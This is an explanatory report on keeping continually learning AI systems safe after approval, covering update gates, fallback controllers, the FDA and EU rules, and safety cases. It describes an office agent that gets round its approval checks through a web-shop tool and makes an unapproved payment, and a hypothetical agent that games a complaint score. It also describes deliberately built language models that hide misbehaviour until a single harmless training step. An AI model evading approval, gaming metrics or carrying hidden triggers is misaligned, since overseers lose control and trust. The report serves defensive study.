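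The developer can let a system move further by checking a version near the edge of the ball and drawing a new ball around it. Scrivens tried this with a simulated robot arm among obstacles. In a typical run, the safety margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten balls. In one of the five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe updates out of 400, even though the method is supposed to accept none. This was probably because L was again an estimate.

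A further experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. Over 200 training steps, 158 versions stayed inside the current ball and the other 42 triggered a new safety check. Each check used ten harmful prompts, and the model passed every check. When Scrivens repeated the training with 50 prompts per check, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version did not pass. The proof only extends the safety of a checked version to nearby ones, so its guarantee cannot be more reliable than the check.

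### Models that a single update can undo

Clean test results for one version of a system can provide no evidence about the next version, even if the update is harmless. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* for black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs.

Two networks that behave identically can respond very differently to the same training step. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1. A second network with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 does the same, so no black-box test can distinguish the two. Each network then takes one gradient descent step, with a step size of 0.1, on an example whose input is 1 and whose correct answer is 2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. In the first network, both weights become 1.1, so its answer to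 the same input rises from 1 to 1.21. In the second, the weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so its answer rises from 1 to about 11.

The theorem applies this idea to larger networks. Suppose two layers of a network compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves every output the same but changes the effect of training. Bakman and colleagues showed that for any forbidden answer, somebody can choose A so that one training step, even on unrelated data, makes the network give that answer. The proof uses a squared-error loss and excludes some special cases, such as data on which the network already makes no errors. A second theorem states that the number of forbidden answers somebody can hide in a network this way grows in proportion to its number of surplus hidden units.

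The researchers then built fragile language models by training Llama-3.2-3B to behave well at first, but to misbehave after a single further training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They did this separately for safety, honesty and privacy. The table shows the results, in per cent, before the further step and after one step on different datasets. Dolly is another collection of instructions, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems.

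| Data for the single step | Safe answers, original model | Safe answers, fragile model | Correct trivia answers, fragile model | Private facts revealed, fragile model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | 97.5 | 95.4 | 54.9 | 0 |
| The same Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 100 |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 100 |
| Dolly | 98.7 | 22.3 | 52.6 | 100 |
| GSM8K | 97.5 | 92.3 | 54.9 | 0 |

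The safety scores come from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that the researchers had not used in training. Results for Mistral-7B were broadly similar. The hidden behaviour mostly carried over to other ordinary instructions but hardly at all to mathematics. The method failed when the step size was a tenth as large.

The theorem and experiments show that such models can exist, but the researchers had to create theirs deliberately. The results don't show whether ordinary training ever produces such an extreme flaw, and the original models in the table barely changed. The result is most worrying if someone might have planted the flaw. The language models did not use the exact construction in the proof, so more thorough testing might have exposed their flaws. However, Bakman and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to pass any fixed benchmark.

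A gate can still catch these failures if it tests the updated version instead of relying on the previous version's results. The fragile models failed the same tests after the update that they had passed before it. Such testing doesn't work for a system that updates its weights in the middle of a task, because the system acts on each update before anyone can test it.

### The improvements that a gate rejects

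Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested how well gates choose between updates. Their agents learned to trade in a market based partly on real cryptocurrency data. The agents kept what they learned in written skill documents, while the model's weights stayed fixed. At each update, an agent proposed several new documents, and the gate either saved one or kept the old one. The researchers then tested every document on trading situations that the gate had not used for its decision.

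Adding safeguards against regressions cut harmful updates, meaning those that lowered trading performance, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised missed improvements from 0% to 16.5%. The share of accepted updates that were real improvements rose from 9.3% to 29.5%. But the gate's tests matched the later results only 56.9% of the time without the safeguards and 55.8% with them. The safeguards therefore helped mainly by accepting fewer updates rather than by recognising good ones more reliably. One would expect this trade-off from Scrivens's bound when a gate becomes stricter without getting better evidence.

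The stricter gate was worth using in that study despite its drawbacks, because the agents performed better in new situations, especially when the market had changed. An experiment with robots had the opposite result. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), Ma and Wu tested two gates on the same series of updates to a robot that learns to push objects. A very strict gate accepted none of the updates, and a less strict one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, the robot learned better when it adopted every update than when it used either gate.

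How strictly updates should be checked depends on the harm a bad one could do. A robot that pushes a block the wrong way can try again, but an office agent with access to the firm's money may make a mistake it cannot undo. Rejecting an update can also be unsafe, because the current version may have failed the same tests.

### Handing control to something simpler

Containment does not require anyone to judge updates. Simplex, an established design for safety-critical control software, lets a complex controller run the system and hands control to a simple, verified one when the system nears a safety boundary. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) adapts this design for machines that keep learning while they operate.

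The state of the machine, such as its position and speed, is a list of numbers s. The engineers define a safety envelope as all the states for which

sᵀPs ≤ 1

where P is a matrix chosen so that every state inside the envelope meets the safety limits. The quantity on the left is 0 at the centre of the envelope and 1 at its edge. The learner controls the machine until the quantity reaches a threshold below 1, which was 0.65 for a four-legged robot. The simple controller, called the teacher, then takes over for a set number of steps, brings the machine back to a safer state and returns control to the learner. The software also replaces the learner's unsafe actions in its training data with the teacher's, so the learner gradually needs less help.

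The researchers proved that while the teacher is in control, a measure of the machine's distance from its target state shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. For example, if each step leaves at most 90% of the distance, 22 steps are enough to reduce it to a tenth. The proof does not depend on what the learner has learned, so no update to the learner can invalidate it. It assumes that the teacher's equations for the machine are nearly right, with an error that changes no faster than a known limit. Unexpected rough ground might keep the error within that limit, but a broken leg probably would not.

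Cao, Mao and colleagues tested the design on a simulated cart balancing a pole and on the four-legged robot. They trained the robot's learner in a simulator, then had the robot walk on a real floor at a different speed. The robot stayed within its safety limits from the first run with the teacher on, but without the teacher it still broke them after 20 more practice runs of 15 seconds each. After 20 runs with the teacher, the researchers switched it off, and the robot walked safely under the learner's control alone. These were short trials with a single robot, but they support the claim that a machine can be safe while its learner is still unreliable.

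The engineering firm could apply the same principle to money. If the agent's unapproved payments for the day came close to a limit, a simple program could take over and hold all further payments for the accountant. This would work because the program can measure the total and holding a payment is nearly always safe. Emails are harder to contain because nobody has a formula for how close a sentence is to offending a supplier, and a backup controller can't retrieve an email once the agent has sent it.

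### Proofs about a modelled world

A research programme called guaranteed safe AI aims to extend this kind of assurance to much more general systems. It requires three components: a mathematical model of the world in which the system will act, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system will meet the specification in that model, either always or with a stated probability.

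An advantage of this approach is that a proof covers every situation the model can represent, including combinations of events that no tester would think of. People also don't have to trust whoever found the proof. A powerful AI system might write it, and a small program that people understand could check it. And they don't always need a proof about the AI system itself. If the engineering firm's accounting program provably blocks unapproved payments above €500 whatever requests it receives, it will block them regardless of what the office agent learns.

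The main objection is that a proof of safety holds only if its model and specification are accurate. To prove that a self-driving car will never hit anybody, its designers would need a model of how pedestrians, toddlers, deer and people riding vehicles not yet invented might move. The car would also have to detect anything unfamiliar, and Dietterich points out that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. A proof of safety in an open world therefore seems unachievable.

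Supporters can reply that narrower proofs are still valuable. A bank might prove that its website is free of a certain kind of programming error. This would rule out attacks that rely on that error, though a criminal could still persuade an employee to reveal a password. A car maker might prove only that its cars always leave enough room to brake, provided other vehicles behave within stated limits. On this view, researchers should state their assumptions openly and measure progress by how many they can remove.

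This is a good defence of such proofs, as long as their assumptions still hold after the system starts learning. The office agent's web shop tool, for example, bypassed the accounting program without breaking any rule in the specification. A developer can reduce this danger by requiring approval for every new tool, account or connection, so that an update can't extend the system beyond what the proof covers without anyone noticing.

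### Harms that nobody has named

These methods can protect against unforeseen causes of a harm once someone has specified the harm itself. For example, the four-legged robot's teacher takes over near the boundary even if no engineer understands why the learner stumbled.

None of these methods protects as well against a harm that nobody has named, because each needs a definition of harm to work. A gate needs a test or a score, Simplex needs a boundary, and a proof needs a specification. Suppose an update teaches the office agent to answer complaints so soothingly that suppliers stop reporting real problems. If the firm counts complaints as failures, the agent's score rises and the gate accepts the update. More testing would only add evidence that the score had risen. The agent breaks no spending limit, so no backup program takes over, and the proofs about payments still hold.

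Restricting how much a system can change, or what it can reach, may prevent some harms that nobody has defined. An agent that can't send email can't mislead suppliers by email, even in ways nobody foresaw. But this protection isn't guaranteed, because nobody can calculate how far it extends. The radius of Scrivens's ball is m/L, where m is the distance from a harm that somebody has defined. For a harm that nobody has defined, m is unknown and may already be zero.

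## How are systems approved when they will change after approval?

Testers and regulators usually examine one version of a product. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a language model as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. If the weights keep changing during use, the model gradually becomes different from the one described in the test report.

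The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant that updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security holes. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss such holes with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns from them. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have an honest purpose, so it also learns to refuse less often. Both test results are now out of date, even though nobody has attacked CodeBot.

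Repeating the tests all the time has its own problem, because CodeBot may learn from the tests and get better at passing them. Testers could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and then discarding it, but they would have to do so again after every significant change. The essay suggests four other measures:

- a limit on how far the model may drift from the version that testers examined
- logs of what it has learned
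- a separation between the parts that learn and the parts responsible for safe behaviour
- continuous monitoring by regulators in place of a single approval

It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. It also suggests checking after each batch of updates that the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still there. This check could mislead, because Cao and colleagues' probe still detected harmful requests in a model that had almost stopped refusing them.

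A test result can stop being valid even if a system's weights stay frozen. Shao and colleagues' programming agent became much less safe from its own notes alone. The essay, however, treats stored memory as a lesser problem because people can delete a harmful document.

### Approving a range of changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has the most developed process for approving systems that will change. The agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Significant changes generally need a new submission. Since December 2022, however, the law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without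 a new submission.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. A description of modifications lists each planned change and says how often updates will happen, whether they will be automatic, and whether they will be the same on every device.
2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass mark for each change in advance.
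3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to work faster, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it clears) stay above set levels. If a retrained version is 20% faster and just as accurate, the manufacturer can release it. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug would require a new submission, because the plan doesn't mention that change.

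The officials also said the impact assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device. This is a sensible baseline because it keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed.

FDA wants plans to contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that keep the device within its intended use. FDA's guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before making a significant change outside the plan, and FDA can go to court to seize a device that departs from its plan.

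In principle, a plan can cover learning without human review. The guidance includes changes that software makes automatically, which FDA calls "continuous learning", and allows for a device that keeps adapting during use. FDA suggests that manufacturers of such devices limit what the automatic updates may do, and urges them to discuss their plans with the agency early.

It is unclear whether FDA has authorised any plan of this kind. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch does not say whether any of those plans allow unreviewed learning. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation.

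One real update under a plan was periodic retraining with permission given in advance, which is much more cautious than continuous learning. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, retrained it and tested it on a locked dataset from patients who did not appear in the training data. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

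FDA's approach therefore certifies a range of changes and the tests for them. It suits infrequent updates better than frequent ones. If one update in 100 were harmful and still passed its tests, a device updated once a year would have about a 10% chance of receiving a harmful update within ten years, while a device updated every day would almost certainly receive one within two years.

The protection also depends on how the plan describes the range of permitted changes. If the engineering firm's office agent had needed such a plan, the note to stop asking about approved things would have been allowed under a plan that let the agent "save users' preferences", but would have needed a fresh approval under one that let it learn only new invoice layouts. The developer could have chosen the narrower wording without foreseeing the April payment, but the agent would then have learned much less.

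### Turning a plan into decisions

Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements, at what thresholds, should trigger an update or a return to an older version. Their software, AEGIS, makes these decisions using rules the manufacturer sets in advance. After each round of retraining, it approves the new version, approves it with conditions, refers it to clinicians or rejects it. A separate alarm warns when the version in use seems unsafe.

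The researchers tried AEGIS on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested every new version on the same 4,067 patients. In one round, sensitivity fell to 0.702, which was above the fixed minimum of 0.66 but clearly below the original model's 0.723. AEGIS therefore referred the new version to clinicians. In another round, they corrupted 25,000 records. AEGIS rejected the retrained model and raised the alarm about the released one, which left no version safe to use.

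These rounds were designed to produce particular decisions, so the results show mainly that the rules worked as written. In a more informative test on real data, AEGIS reliably detected when patients came from a different hospital once it had batches of about 500, and it raised no false alarms. However, it detects only changes in the patients' data and would miss a change in how those data relate to the disease.

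What AEGIS approves depends heavily on its thresholds. In the ninth round, it approved a version with a specificity of 0.856, compared with 0.933 for the original, so the share of patients without sepsis who would trigger a false warning rose from 6.7% to 14.4%. The new version also detected more real cases, and a hospital might have welcomed the trade-off, but the rules did not require a clinician to review it. The thresholds were only illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

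The American system is weaker at detecting failures after release. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports of harm or malfunction involving AI devices, which concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event, so no one has to tell the FDA about it.

Generative AI will make this weakness more serious. A device that uses it can change through its prompts, guardrails and information retrieval as well as its model (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any such device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on these devices, which asks 26 questions, some of them about AI agents. Lenz stresses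 in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would move FDA from certifying a range of changes towards certifying a process for noticing and responding to problems. Accepting more uncertainty would be unwise unless the monitoring improved first.

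Manufacturers may also let a language model judge which update is best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's discussion paper does not say what evidence such a choice would need, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update a model selects. This is reasonable because, in a review of 49 healthcare studies that used language models as judges, 13 had no human expert check the judge.

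### The European rules

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include most medical AI. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines roughly as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

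Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's approach, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be. The rule could therefore allow almost any change if vague descriptions are accepted, or exclude most of what a learning system does if it is read strictly.

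Article 15 covers a risk particular to learning systems, which is that a system's biased outputs may become part of the data it later learns from and so strengthen the bias. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any such feedback loops. The office agent could develop a similar loop if it learned what a normal invoice looks like from invoices it had paid by mistake. The rule is useful because it requires developers to look for one known mechanism, but it does not require them to prove that no other mechanism exists.

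The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents. An explanatory recital at the start of the Act describes this monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to "learn", according to the AI Act Explorer. Formally, then, certification under the Act covers both a range of changes and a process for responding to problems.

Nobody yet knows how well this works for medical devices, because even on the original timetable none would have had to meet the duties for high-risk systems yet. Those duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. When the European Commission proposed amending the Act, it suggested postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the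 changes that the resulting regulation of 8 July 2026 made.

An older EU law also covers medical devices, and it has no equivalent exception for planned changes. An update may therefore require a new assessment, and the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change control plans to that law, but only for changes that a manufacturer can foresee when applying for approval. The office agent would probably need none of these assessments, because paying a firm's invoices is not among the Act's high-risk uses.

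### Unknown dangers on the road

Cars meet unforeseen situations even when their software never changes. The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cars that cause harm although no part has broken, such as one whose camera can't pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. It sorts driving scenarios in two ways, by whether the engineers know about them and by whether the car handles them safely:

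| | The car is safe | The car is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the scenario** | Confirm by testing | Redesign the car or restrict where it drives |
| **Engineers don't know the scenario** | No harm results | Search for such scenarios and show that few remain |

When a search discovers an unknown unsafe scenario, the scenario becomes known and the engineers can deal with it. The standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is low enough to meet a target set beforehand, but it doesn't require that every unsafe scenario be found. It also requires monitoring once the cars are in use.

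A manufacturer would need an enormous amount of test driving to support this argument. In an example from Dietterich, the acceptable risk for a self-driving lorry on a motorway is one death per 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 300 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand lorries driving day and night would need 34 years, and the result would apply only to software that had not changed during that time.

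Manufacturers therefore also rely on simulation. Dietterich describes a method that learns where a system tends to fail and concentrates its tests there. When researchers applied it to software that detects runways, 57.2% of the simulated cases were failures, compared with 0.6% when they chose cases at random. They then used importance sampling to estimate the real failure rate at 0.58%.

This finds rare combinations of familiar things far more efficiently than driving does. But the estimate relies on a model of what normally happens, and it leaves out any scenario the simulator can't produce, however common on real roads. The method therefore reduces the number of untested scenarios much more than the number of unimagined ones.

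Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, raised a deeper objection in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Finding and fixing surprises one by one works only if there are few enough kinds. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once in 100 hours on average. If there are 100 kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 hours, engineers can solve the problem by fixing all 100. If there are a million kinds, each occurring once in 100 million hours, surprises are just as frequent, but fixing 100 kinds removes only 0.01% of the danger.

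A manufacturer can't easily tell which case it is in, but if almost every surprise in testing is of a new kind, that suggests the second. Koopman concluded that cars must be able to detect when a situation is new and stay safe while working out how to respond. The safety argument then depends on detecting new situations, which can't be done with certainty.

When a car keeps learning, an update that helps it recognise cyclists might make it worse at recognising wheelchairs. A scenario that engineers had confirmed as safe would then become dangerous without anyone knowing. The earlier safety argument does not cover this change unless the manufacturer repeats the relevant tests. ISO 21448 supports a judgement about a particular version of a car and about the process for finding its remaining dangers, but the judgement about the car needs renewing whenever the car changes.

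### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One way to keep it current is to attach measurements to its claims. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that Koopman helped write, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each has a threshold, and crossing it means that a claim in the safety case may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

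*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this idea to the most capable AI systems. Software would link each claim to its evidence and indicators, so that when a measurement changed, the developer could see which parts of the argument needed revision. The researchers demonstrated the approach on a template for arguing that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. There is no record yet of how the approach performs during the life of a real system.

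For the office agent, one claim might be that no money leaves the firm without a person's approval. A good indicator would be the difference between the total spent on the firm's bank and card statements and the total that people had approved. If the agent began buying supplies from a web shop without approval, the next comparison would show a difference, even though nobody had foreseen that the agent would use a web shop.

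An indicator is useful only if someone acts when the threshold is crossed. The developer needs to decide beforehand who will stop the agent and which older version will replace it. It also needs to check that the older version still passes the current tests. Otherwise, continuous monitoring, which NIST also recommends, can record a failure without stopping it. Regulators would need continuing access too, since a developer under commercial pressure may be slow to conclude that its own safety case has failed.

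Certifying such a process leaves open which changes the system may make by itself. Dietterich suggests that a self-driving car might safely add a newly discovered hazard to the areas that its route planner avoids, or prepare data for people to use in retraining. The first change only makes the car more careful. The engineering firm could apply the same principle by letting the agent immediately save any rule to ask more often, while any rule to ask less often waits for the accountant's approval. The note that led to the April payment would then have needed approval, though the accountant might well have given it. Extra caution can also do harm, for example if the agent holds back an urgent payment, so somebody needs to watch the effects of even these changes.
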